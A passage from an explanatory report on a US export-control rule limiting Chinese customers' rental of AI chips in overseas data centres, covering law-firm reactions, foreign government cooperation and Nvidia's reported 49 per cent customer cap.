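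Legal 500 concludes that the rule materially narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company can still rent a small number of chips abroad without a licence, unless it is the main user of the site, and foreign customers can still use ordinary software on American servers.

### First responses

Much of the early legal commentary concerned cost and uncertainty. Holland & Knight expects a significant burden for companies throughout the supply chain, from chipmakers to cloud providers. Morrison Foerster encourages clients to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will combine linked sites. These firms advise companies that would have to comply, so they have reason to emphasise the difficulties. But their questions about definitions are legitimate, because until BIS answers them, two careful operators could reach different conclusions about the same rental.

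BIS will also need help from foreign governments such as Malaysia's, which has begun collecting customer information. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. A government that wants data centres therefore has a reason to cooperate, though it may resent having to collect the information on American terms.

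Nvidia has reportedly capped Chinese customers at 49 per cent. If the cap applies to their combined share of a data centre's computing, it would keep the site below the older control's 50 per cent test. A site with 1,547 H100s could still reach the new threshold, because 49 per cent of that is 758 chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could stay within the cap and supply Chinese customers with more than six times the computing that § 744.24 allows without a licence. Nvidia would also depend on operators to tell it who their customers were.
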